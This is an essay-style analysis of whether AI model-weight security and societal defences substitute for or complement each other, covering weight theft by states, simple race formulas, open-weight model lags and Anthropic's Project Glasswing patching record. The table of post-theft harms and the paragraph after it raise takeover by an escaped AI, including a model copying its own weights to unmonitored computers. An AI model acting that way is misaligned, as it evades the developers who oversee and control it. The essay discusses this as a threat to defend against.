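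Levin also assumes that X would use the extra time well. He worries more about a leader that develops superintelligence in secret and tries to seize power. He accepts that if AI systems are unlikely to escape control and coups are a greater danger, the world probably needs more advanced AI projects rather than fewer. A theft might then help prevent one group from becoming too powerful.

### Theft first, security afterwards

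Greenblatt's scenario, from the same exchange, concerns the timing of security:

1. A company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research about ten times faster. It does so mainly for commercial reasons, and the risk of theft doesn't deter it.
2. China steals the model immediately.
3. The American government then secures the company, so later models are safe from theft.
4. China can already do AI research much faster, so the United States races to build AI much smarter than humans in order to stay ahead.

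In this scenario, the United States still has to race because its strong security arrives after the theft that matters most. Greenblatt argues that if extreme security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations. He thinks this would probably delay the most dangerous systems. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, China similarly steals a model called Agent-2, and the theft intensifies its rivalry with the United States.

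A developer without adequate security might instead pause to improve it, and the pause could also be useful for safety. Greenblatt doubts that a developer would pause if AI were advancing quickly. He also thinks the pause might come too early, since it would be most useful once the developer had AI capable of transforming research. According to Aschenbrenner, if security takes years to build and the model is almost ready, the leading developer must either press ahead and risk handing the model to a rival, or wait and risk losing its lead.

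If China steals a model, resilience measures such as patched software may prevent China from using it in some cyberattacks, but they don't slow down Chinese AI research that uses the model. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that protecting weights from states needs new hardware and data centre designs, which take years to develop. Work on security against states would therefore have to begin well before a model can automate research, even if society's resilience is improving quickly.

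Habryka doubts that such security is possible. He thinks attackers have a large advantage over defenders of any system that needs internet access or that thousands of people can use, and he expects both to be true of deployed models. He may be too pessimistic, and RAND's experts disagreed about the highest security levels. But if he is right, security may only delay a theft by a state or make it more expensive, and resilience would not protect the leader's relative position.

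### Whether limited computing power stops the thief

Habryka also argued that small groups could do little harm with a stolen model. He estimated that using it for dangerous actions would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which would be hard to hide. Levin agreed that theft would matter less if going from automated research to a global catastrophe took a huge amount of computing power.

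This reply is stronger for harms that depend on relative capabilities than for harms that require only a fixed capability. Automating AI research means running many copies of a model and testing their ideas with expensive experiments. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that a biological attack might need only a recipe, which a model could produce with little computing power, and that the attacker would not need the model after that. Limited computing power therefore does least to stop the kind of attack that DNA screening and vaccines address.

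It also does less to stop the states most likely to steal weights for research. In Levin's example, Y has a fifth of X's computing power and still worries X. Aschenbrenner thought China might eventually build larger data centres than the United States. A stolen model could also help the thief find more efficient training methods and so do more with the computing power it has.

### Whether shared access would calm rivals

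Habryka questioned whether security reduces racing. If a country can't see how capable its rival's AI is, it may speed up for fear that the rival is far ahead. He suspected the best outcome might be for major nations to have access to each other's models. He drew an analogy to nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries are equally strong, but each thinks there is a 30% chance the other is well ahead. Each builds more weapons to be safe, sees the other doing the same, and builds still more. If they could count each other's weapons, they might both stop.

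Levin objected that stealing a model gives a country the model, whereas counting a rival's nuclear weapons doesn't give it any weapons. Having more bombs also helps only a little in making others, while an AI model can help build its successor. Habryka agreed that the best model's spread would let more people use it for AI research, and that this was an important argument against it spreading. He thought computing power would probably matter more than the weights, which would make the comparison with nuclear weapons closer, but he was unsure whether security makes racing better or worse.

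Some recent economic models support his concern about secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines agreements in which AI companies limit how fast they advance, and assumes that rivals can see a company's new capabilities only after it deploys them. A longer delay lets a company that breaks the agreement build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking it more attractive.

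But visibility alone isn't enough. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies compete while each advance raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. If news of a rival's decision to stop travels slowly, both may race until the disaster happens. If each has little trust that the other is rational, they always race until it happens. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 468* (2026) that in the paper's results, somewhat faster news can make matters worse at intermediate levels of trust, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Only much faster news makes early stopping stable again.

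In *Racing to Ruin*, each company needs to know whether its rival has stopped, and stolen weights are a poor way to find out. A stolen model shows how capable the rival was on the day of the theft, but not whether it has since trained something better. The thief would have to keep stealing models to stay informed, and every theft would also improve its own research.

Countries could also share information without sharing the weights. When someone in the exchange suggested limited access over the internet, Habryka replied that a country couldn't easily tell whether it was using its rival's best model or a deliberately weakened one. He thought that if it could, it would get much of the same benefit. The remaining benefit of weak security is that it can discourage investment in racing, because developers are less able to keep what they build. Jordan also makes this argument in *Peter Jordan's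 quick takes*, but Habryka considered it less important than verification. His argument therefore mainly supports finding better ways to verify AI capabilities, for which weak weight security is a harmful substitute.

A secure lead could also make the follower more reckless. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes this danger, but a result from an idealised race may not apply to governments.

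### Protections that still work against a rival state

Patches, separated networks and backups still limit the damage when a state uses a stolen model to attack another country's power grid. Screening DNA orders is much weaker against a government that can make the DNA in its own laboratories. None of these measures protects people whose own government uses a stolen model for mass surveillance.

To protect its relative position after a theft, a country needs other measures that still work once the weights are stolen. Toner considers export controls on advanced chips useless for stopping someone from running a few chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the huge clusters that train frontier models. Levin's example shows roughly how much such controls would have to achieve. In it, X has five times Y's computing power. Y's shortest step would take one month with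 X's computing power, so it takes five months with Y's own, and that is X's margin after a theft. For a margin of 17 months, X would need 17 times Y's computing power.

Toner also sees promise in chip features that could help verify a US-China agreement on AI, although they need much more technical work. Such features would address the lack of verification in Levin's example without giving Y the model. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence, in which each country expects its rivals to disable any project that tries to gain a dangerous lead. All of these measures would still work after a theft, but they rely on power and agreements between states, and most organisations that build societal resilience are not involved in them. Clark reports that the think tank IFP likewise lists investing in resilience, developing verification technology and extending the American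 lead as separate categories of policy.

### Where resilience can replace weight security

The following judgments assume that only the thief gains the capability, and that no equally good open-weight model is available.

| Harm after a theft | Substitution | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by novices and criminals | Available | Patches and backups work whoever holds the model |
| A pathogen made by a novice | Partial | Screening and vaccines help, but one failure could be catastrophic |
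| A state's attack on civilian infrastructure | Partial | The same defences help, but states have more skill and can persist |
| Repression by the state that stole the model | Absent | The victims live under the government that holds it |
| New weapons and other military gains | Mostly absent | The damage depends on relative strength |
| Faster AI research by a rival | Absent | Domestic defences don't slow foreign research |
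| Takeover by a stolen or escaped AI | Partial at first, then perhaps absent | Defences may stop a limited system, but nobody has experience with a much more capable one |

The last row includes a possibility from Banerjee's list, that the model itself could steal its weights by copying them to computers its developer doesn't monitor. Ordinary defences could hinder such a system as long as it still needed to break into poorly protected computers or order DNA.

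The amount of harm from theft that resilience does not reduce (R) depends on the model. If a model barely speeds up research and has little military value, R is small, and a resilient society can accept weaker security. As models take over more AI research, R grows, and the security needed against states depends increasingly on it.

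## How much time security buys for defences

Patched software and screened DNA orders limit the damage from a stolen model only if they are in place when an attacker starts using it. Most such defences take months or years to prepare, so weight security may be most valuable for the time it gives defenders. That time runs out when someone steals the weights, or when others build or publish an equally capable model.

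### Permanent scarcity or a useful delay

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states, much as they restrict enriched uranium. Under this policy, which the paper calls nonproliferation, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, while developers would protect their weights and add safeguards against misuse by customers. The policy has no end date. Once someone publishes instructions for making a bioweapon, anyone can use them indefinitely, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the same is true of the weights of a model that can help make one.

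They want developers to withstand well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders with ideological motives, roughly RAND's SL3, but they call security against a superpower implausible. That level of security could take years of extreme effort and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also argue that publishing such weights may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make bioweapons.

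Toner wrote her essay on adaptation buffers partly as a reply to this paper. She argues that nobody can restrict a fixed capability for long, because something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The research organisation Epoch AI has since found a shorter delay of a year or less, according to an August 2025 summary listed in its *Open-weight models*.

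The adaptation buffer is the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Weight security lengthens the buffer by delaying wide availability, as does the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. Better forecasting lengthens it by starting it earlier, and Toner gives the example of trials that measure how much a model helps people make bioweapons. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

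Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. New techniques might suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive within a few years of one another.

In the short term, the two views recommend similar security, since both favour keeping weights from criminals. One view aims to keep the weights scarce permanently, and security can achieve that without any new defences. The other aims to delay access while defences are built, so security helps little unless defenders finish some of them before the delay ends, and working fast helps defenders little if it ends immediately. This suggests that security and resilience are complements, but whether they are depends on how fast each side moves and on what happens when a defence arrives late.

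### A race between theft and defence

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for this kind of race, in which a developer lets selected defenders use a model before releasing it to the public. Similarly, someone who finds a software flaw may give the company time to fix it before announcing it. The head start helps only if the defenders deploy their protection before the public release and before attackers get an adequate substitute for the model. That means there must be time to install a patch as well as write it, because a patch protects people only once they have installed it.

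Commey assumes that each event has a constant yearly rate, so a defence that isn't ready yet is as likely to become ready next month as in the first month. A deployment rate (μ) of 0.5 per year means an average wait of two years, and a theft rate (λ) of 4 per year means an average of three months.

Setting the public release aside for now, the defence wins if it becomes ready at some time t and nobody has stolen the weights by then. The probability density of the defence becoming ready at t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the weights are still safe is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up over all possible times gives

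chance that the defence is ready first = μ / (μ + λ).

The odds that a defence is ready before a theft succeeds are μ to λ. If defences become ready at twice the rate at which thieves succeed, the odds are two to one.

Commey's attack rate combines theft with every other route to the capability, and he doesn't ask whether security and resilience are substitutes. The illustrative calculations in the rest of this section extend his formula to that question, using assumed rates and with λ referring to theft alone.

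Suppose a defence is worthless unless it is ready before the theft. A small reduction in the theft rate λ then raises the chance that the defence is ready in time by μ / (μ + λ)² per unit of reduction, where μ is the rate at which defences become ready. If λ is larger than μ, this benefit rises with μ, so security and resilience are complements. If μ is larger, the benefit falls as μ rises, and they are substitutes.

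| | Slow defence, fast thief (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) | Fast defence, slow thief (μ = 4, λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11% | 89% |
| Theft rate halved | 20% | 94% |
| Deployment rate doubled | 20% | 94% |
| Both | 33% | 97% |

With a slow defence and a fast thief, halving the theft rate adds 9 percentage points on its own, but 13 if deployment speed has also doubled. With a fast defence and a slow thief, it adds 5 points on its own and only 3 after deployment improves. The earlier example of attackers and limited defensive capacity showed the same pattern, with badly exposed societies gaining most from improving both. The dividing line at λ = μ holds for small changes, since a large improvement can cross it.

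The rates for the slow defence come from Commey, who uses them to show that a long head start can be almost useless. With those rates, defenders have an 11% chance with a one-year window and still only about 11% with an endless one. In his more hopeful main example, selected defenders take about five months on average and attackers just over a year. The formula then gives the defence a 72% chance without a deadline, and security and resilience would be substitutes. He describes both sets of numbers as illustrative and lists the real rates among the quantities that nobody has measured. The rates must also vary between defences. A browser can update itself in days, but a water company may need years to replace its control equipment.

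Assuming constant rates overstates the chance that slow projects finish in time, because it allows a two-year project to finish in its first week. If a defence instead always takes exactly two years, and the theft rate is 4 per year, the chance that the weights are still safe when it is ready falls from 11% to 0.03%. Halving either the theft rate or the building time raises the chance to 1.8%, and halving both raises it to about 14%. Security and resilience are much stronger complements under this assumption, since neither improvement achieves much alone.

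An earlier forecast can help more than slowing theft or speeding up deployment. Assume constant rates again, with a deployment rate (μ) of 0.5 per year and a theft rate (λ) of 4 per year. If defenders start work a year before the model exists, they have a 39% chance of finishing before there is anything to steal. Their overall chance of finishing before a theft is 46%, compared with 33% if they instead halved the theft rate and doubled the deployment rate. This head start is possible only for defences that don't require the new model, such as stockpiles of protective equipment. Defenders can't use a model to search for software flaws until it has been trained.

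### When a late defence still helps

Many harms continue for as long as people remain exposed. If criminals use a stolen model for fraud or ransomware, a defence that arrives a year after the theft still prevents the attacks that would have followed. In such cases, how long people are exposed matters more than whether the defence is ready before the theft.

A defence takes 1/μ years on average. Until either the defence is ready or someone steals the weights, which takes 1/(μ + λ) years on average, nobody is exposed. Subtracting this safe period gives

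expected exposed period = 1/μ − 1/(μ + λ).

A small reduction in the theft rate now shortens the exposure by 1/(μ + λ)² per unit of reduction. This benefit always falls as μ rises, so if harm grows in proportion to the length of the exposure, security and resilience are substitutes at any combination of rates.

With μ at 0.5 and λ at 4, the expected exposure is about 21 months. Halving the theft rate shortens it by about 2.1 months, to 19. Doubling the deployment rate shortens it by nearly a year, to less than 10 months, although in the race the two changes had exactly the same effect. Once the deployment rate has doubled, halving the theft rate shortens the exposure by about 1.6 months, to 8.

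The difference arises because a theft in the race makes all unfinished defensive work worthless, so defenders need security to last until they finish. If harm accumulates instead, their work keeps its value, and most of the exposure comes after the theft, when weight security can no longer affect it but faster deployment can.

Many real attacks fall between these cases, since attackers need time to plan after they get a model. Suppose they aim for a single catastrophic attack, and become ready to carry it out at a yearly rate of κ after the theft. The catastrophe happens only if both the theft and the attack come before the defence:

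chance of catastrophe = λ/(μ + λ) × κ/(μ + κ).

Security and resilience are complements, meaning that the benefit of security rises with μ, when λ > μ + 2μ²/κ. If attackers strike immediately, κ is very large and the condition becomes λ > μ, as in the race. If attackers take a very long time to strike, the condition fails and the two are substitutes.

At a theft rate of 4, security and resilience are complements for a slow defence (μ = 0.5) unless attackers take more than seven years on average to strike. For a faster defence (μ = 2), they are complements only if attackers take less than three months on average. The slow projects that protect against a single devastating attack therefore need strong weight security the most.

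The first attacks may also be small enough to serve as a warning. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. He expects governments to react strongly to the first small attack, before a large one becomes possible. The danger would then be more like an accumulating harm, where a late response still does a lot of good. But he accepts that bioterrorism is rare and AI advances quickly, so there might be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. In that case, defences would have to be ready before the first attack.

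### The limit set by other routes to the capability

Perfect weight security wouldn't give defenders unlimited time, because someone else may develop the same capability and publish it. Commey's full formula has room for a deadline, τ:

chance that the defence is ready in time = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In his model, τ is the date the developer plans to release its own model. We can use the same formula for the catch-up lag, the time until others reach the capability without stealing the weights. This assumes that attackers get the capability on a known date, which is a simplification.

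Suppose a defence takes an average of two years (μ = 0.5), thieves take an average of one (λ = 1), and others catch up after six months. The table also gives the expected exposed period for the same deadline.

| | Chance of being ready in time | Expected exposed period |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18% | 19.8 months |
| Perfect security | 22% | 18.7 months |
| Deployment rate doubled | 32% | 8.2 months |
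| Both | 39% | 7.3 months |

Perfect security raises the chance that the defence is ready in time by only 4 or 5 percentage points, because in most cases the defence would miss the six-month deadline anyway. Doubling the deployment rate adds 14 points. Fast defenders gain more from security, nearly 8 points, so security and fast deployment are complements on this measure. Measured by the length of the exposed period, they are again substitutes, since perfect security shortens that period by 1.1 months if deployment is slow and 0.9 months if it is fast.

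With perfect security, the defence's chance of being ready in time is 1 − e^(−μτ), where τ is the time others take to catch up and 1/μ is the defence's average deployment time. Spending more on security cannot raise this chance. If others catch up after six months, a defence must take about 2.6 months or less to deploy on average to have a 90% chance of being ready. A defence that takes two years on average would need a catch-up time of 4.6 years for the same chance.

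The deadline also changes when security and resilience are complements rather than substitutes. Without a deadline, they were complements in the race only when thieves were faster than defenders. With one, they are complements at any theft rate if the catch-up lag is shorter than the average time needed to deploy the defence. Few defences are ready by such an early deadline, so making them faster greatly increases the number of cases where a theft would have made a difference.

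### How far open-weight models are behind

Researchers usually estimate the lag by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the basic method, which is to take an open model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between their release dates. By this method, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, took 3.4 months to match GPT-5.4.

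Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models using Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They found that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch reported in October 2025. The average gap was 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are uncertain. Epoch gave the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range from about 148 to 159, which includes the central scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart.

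General ability may be a poor guide to dangerous abilities, so the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security experience to problems for experts. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

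AISI also ran the models on simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack by themselves. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier, which was not among the best at hacking even then. AISI gives this evidence less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and the networks had no active defenders. AISI used both kinds of test to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

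More recent results suggest a similar or slightly longer lag. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*). In the spring, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks in five fields. The public could not have seen two of those benchmarks in advance.

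| Organisation | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson at Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, mostly writing exploits | 6 to 7 months |

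These results don't show whether the hacking lag has shortened or lengthened since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests. The public benchmarks may also make open models look too good. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks, although some of that may come from outside companies running the open models badly. AISI thought its own setup slightly underestimated open models. A lag of four to eight months seems reasonable for planning and matches the general range in AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

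The lag after a sudden advance could be quite different from the average. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 flaws from the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. The average lag can therefore understate the delay for the most dangerous skills.

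### Why this is not an attacker's waiting time

We can't infer how long a particular attacker must wait from the lag between release dates. Commey treats the two as separate quantities and says that current measurements don't establish the attacker's rate.

The two periods can start at different times. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a thief can steal it during that time. Defenders may also get early access or start work based on a forecast. If a developer tests a model privately for three months and an open model matches it six months after release, someone relying on the open model waits nine months from the end of training, while a thief may wait much less.

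They can also end at different times. An attacker might get enough help from a weaker model, bypass a closed model's safeguards, or buy access through an intermediary. But downloading the weights may not be enough. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening its online service, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A small criminal group may have to rent computers or wait for a smaller model. Once the group can run a model, using it may be cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long hacking attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

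Benchmarks also test only part of an attack. Criminals still have to choose targets, get into their systems and stay there undetected, and some groups do this much better than others. A benchmark can show that two models have similar skills without showing that any group can use either model in a real attack.

We also can't measure the lag for the newest models, because we can calculate a lag only after an open model has caught up. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, the best closed model already scored much higher, and nobody yet knew how long open models would take to match it. A lag of 3.4 months therefore doesn't mean that defenders had 3.4 months to prepare for the strongest model then available.

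For these reasons, using a measured lag as τ gives only a rough indication of the available time. It is most relevant to attackers who can't steal weights or train their own models and have to wait for a model they can download, and it has little relevance to a state with a skilled intelligence service.

### Whether restrictions could lengthen the lead

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who writes about AI policy, thinks nonproliferation will probably fail and will gain a few months at best. Closed developers already hide much of their models' reasoning to prevent distillation, and Anthropic blocks Chinese customers, yet open models have stayed close behind. He argues that Chinese companies have made real advances of their own, and that stopping them from copying might push them to innovate more. When one company shows that something is possible, rivals know where to direct their effort.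 Even if nobody publishes a stronger model, attackers can get more out of existing ones with better supporting software.

Kapoor concludes that governments have a few months and should use them to give defenders wide access to AI and make society more resilient. An American lead prevents cyberattacks only if someone uses it to find and fix flaws.

Anthropic is more optimistic about restrictions. In May 2026 it published two scenarios for competition between the United States and China in 2028. In the better one for the United States, governments tighten controls on advanced chips and disrupt distillation. According to HODL FM, the company said this might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if governments acted soon. Anthropic repeated its case in a letter to two senators on 10 June, in which it accused Alibaba of copying Claude's capabilities. According to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of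 More Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic asked for export controls on computing power, and for clearer competition law so that American companies could share information about distillation attacks.

This disagreement affects the value of model-weight security. The figures below use the same assumed rates as before, with two years to deploy a defence and one year for a theft.

| Catch-up lag | Chance of being ready in time, ordinary security | Chance with perfect security |
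|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13% | 15% |
| 12 months | 26% | 39% |
| 24 months | 32% | 63% |

Perfect weight security adds only about 2 percentage points if Kapoor is right and the lag stays at about four months, but it would add more than 30 if Anthropic's measures against distillation extended the lag to two years. A longer lag is also much less useful without good security, because a thief could end it at any time by stealing the weights. In this example, weight security and measures against distillation each make the other more valuable.

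The evidence doesn't settle which of them is right. Kapoor's observation that open models have kept up is weaker evidence than it seems, because we don't know how far behind they would be if the closed developers had done nothing. Distillation has continued despite the restrictions, so the present lag partly reflects restrictions that didn't work. Anthropic's report that Zhipu gave up copying its Fable model suggests that stronger restrictions can work, but Anthropic would benefit from weaker competitors. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of a seven-month American lead and suggests that the lead may be growing, though it would have to grow considerably to reach Anthropic's lower figure.

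A lead over China is also different from the time defenders have before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. American companies publish weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025, and one capable release from any country could end that time early. Commey adds that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is therefore closer to a best case for defenders than to a period they can count on.

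### When security stops criminals but not states

Weight security can give defenders more time against some attackers than against others. A developer that reaches SL3 may keep out most criminals but not a leading state. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this outcome because their main concern is terrorism.

If others will catch up soon, this partial security may delay criminals almost as long as perfect security would. Suppose that reaching SL3 cuts the rate of theft by criminals from 3 a year to 0.2, while a defence takes two years on average and others catch up after six months. The chance that the defence is ready before criminals have the capability rises from 12% to 21%. Perfect security would raise it only to 22%. For harms that mainly come from criminals, the developer would gain little by going beyond SL3, and the money might do more good if spent on deploying defences faster.

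The case of states is different. *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* argues that if AI advances quickly, China will probably steal the key early models because American companies will have weak security. It expects security at SL3 or below when AI first speeds up research tenfold, and perhaps up to SL4 when AI outperforms top human experts, with theft still likely at both stages. It also argues that the success of China's own developers makes little difference to the US-China gap, which depends more on computing power. Their success does make weight security somewhat less attractive, since a stronger rival gains less from a theft and can use a stolen model sooner. The essay still favours better security and considers it very important before AI becomes far more capable than people.

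A state that steals a model may have good reasons to keep it secret, in which case criminals still have to wait for an open model. But the state might share the weights with hackers who work for it, or lose them to another thief. If either happens often enough, security that stops only criminals will provide less time than calculated.

Secrecy also makes the end of the buffer hard to recognise. When a company publishes an open-weight model, defenders know that anyone can now use it. If a state secretly steals a model, the operators of a power grid may believe they have months left to prepare when the attacker already has it.

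## Whether defenders use the time

Delaying attackers reduces harm only if defenders finish some of their work during the delay. The best recent evidence of how much they finish comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public so that these organisations could repair important software first.

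### What Project Glasswing can show

Glasswing tests restricted access. Anthropic chose who could use the model and kept the weights, so the results show what defenders do with a head start, but not whether a capable thief could have taken the weights. Glasswing therefore provides evidence about the deployment rate (μ) in the earlier model of a race between theft and defence, but almost no evidence about the theft rate (λ).

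It also has no comparison group. Nobody can observe how many attacks would have followed a public release in April, or how many of the same flaws defenders would have fixed with weaker models. Mozilla's results allow a rough comparison. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

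Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models involved. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that nobody has changed the details. But they can't judge a finding while its details are secret.

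### From discovery to patch

Before a flaw is repaired, someone has to find it, check that it is real and tell the developer. The developer then has to write and release a patch, and users have to install it.

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, and most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so the figure measures only discovery. It may also be too high if it relies on the model's own severity ratings. When reviewers checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, they confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as serious.

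The record is fuller for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) record the counts from May, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives the latest ones.

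| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | No count | No count |

The first delay is in human review, before maintainers hear about a possible flaw. At the average pace since May, the outside firms would need more than three years to review the remaining 31,590 possible flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) also names human checking as the company's bottleneck.

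Anthropic has responded by sending some reports without an outside review. These made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in November. In October it also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the model's findings directly. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which 85 of 97 findings met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure.

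The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), of the 34 Anthropic reports they had published by early November, they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. This is consistent with outside firms having confirmed 94% of reviewed findings by November, because VulnCheck links the curl reports to OSS Scanner, which skips that review. The curl case shows that skipping the review can shift the work to maintainers.

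Some maintainers also received reports of the same flaw more than once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) puts the number of unreviewed reports in October at nearly 5,000. The November total is lower, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the company's reported findings turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

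Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with a model weaker than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers had patched 629 in seven months. The two figures may cover flaws of different severity, but Anthropic's explanation is that businesses can fix their code without going through volunteers and a formal disclosure process, which plausibly accounts for much of the gap.

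The number of flaws Microsoft fixes has grown even more. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company fixed 1,093 in November, compared with around 100 a month a year earlier, and more than 5,100 in the year to date. Microsoft says advances in AI helped it find and fix so many. The growth can't all be due to Glasswing, since other models also find flaws. The number of patches also doesn't show how many known flaws Microsoft has yet to fix.

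### Why a low early patch count need not mean failure

By 22 May, maintainers had patched 6% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. They had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 that Anthropic estimated to be serious. It was too early to judge these figures, although they looked poor.

Anthropic follows a common software industry convention of keeping the details of a newly found flaw private for 90 days. If a patch arrives sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 days after its release, so that users can install it before attackers learn how the flaw works. A maintainer told of a flaw on the day Glasswing started had used only half of the 90 days by 22 May, and many flaws were reported later. Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

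The convention sets a date for publication but doesn't oblige anyone to write a patch. VulnCheck also points to 14-day extensions and broader exceptions in Anthropic's policy, which make the deadline less clear. Pogorelec reports that findings no person has checked have no mandatory 90-day deadline.

By 2 November, every report sent before 22 May was more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those first 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have been unpatched as far as Anthropic knew. Some of those may be duplicates, silent fixes or flaws that maintainers decided not to fix, but most of the shortfall can no longer be due to the 90-day period. Since May, Anthropic has sent about 21 reports a day on average, while maintainers have released about three patches a day.

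Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Anthropic also acknowledged in the same update that the security community was already overloaded, and that some maintainers had asked for slower disclosure so they had time to design patches.

VulnCheck analyst Patrick Garrity was more critical. He counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, and called the result "a staggering failure". The ledger includes a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference from the dashboard's 629. Garrity also took the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that its own models found twice.

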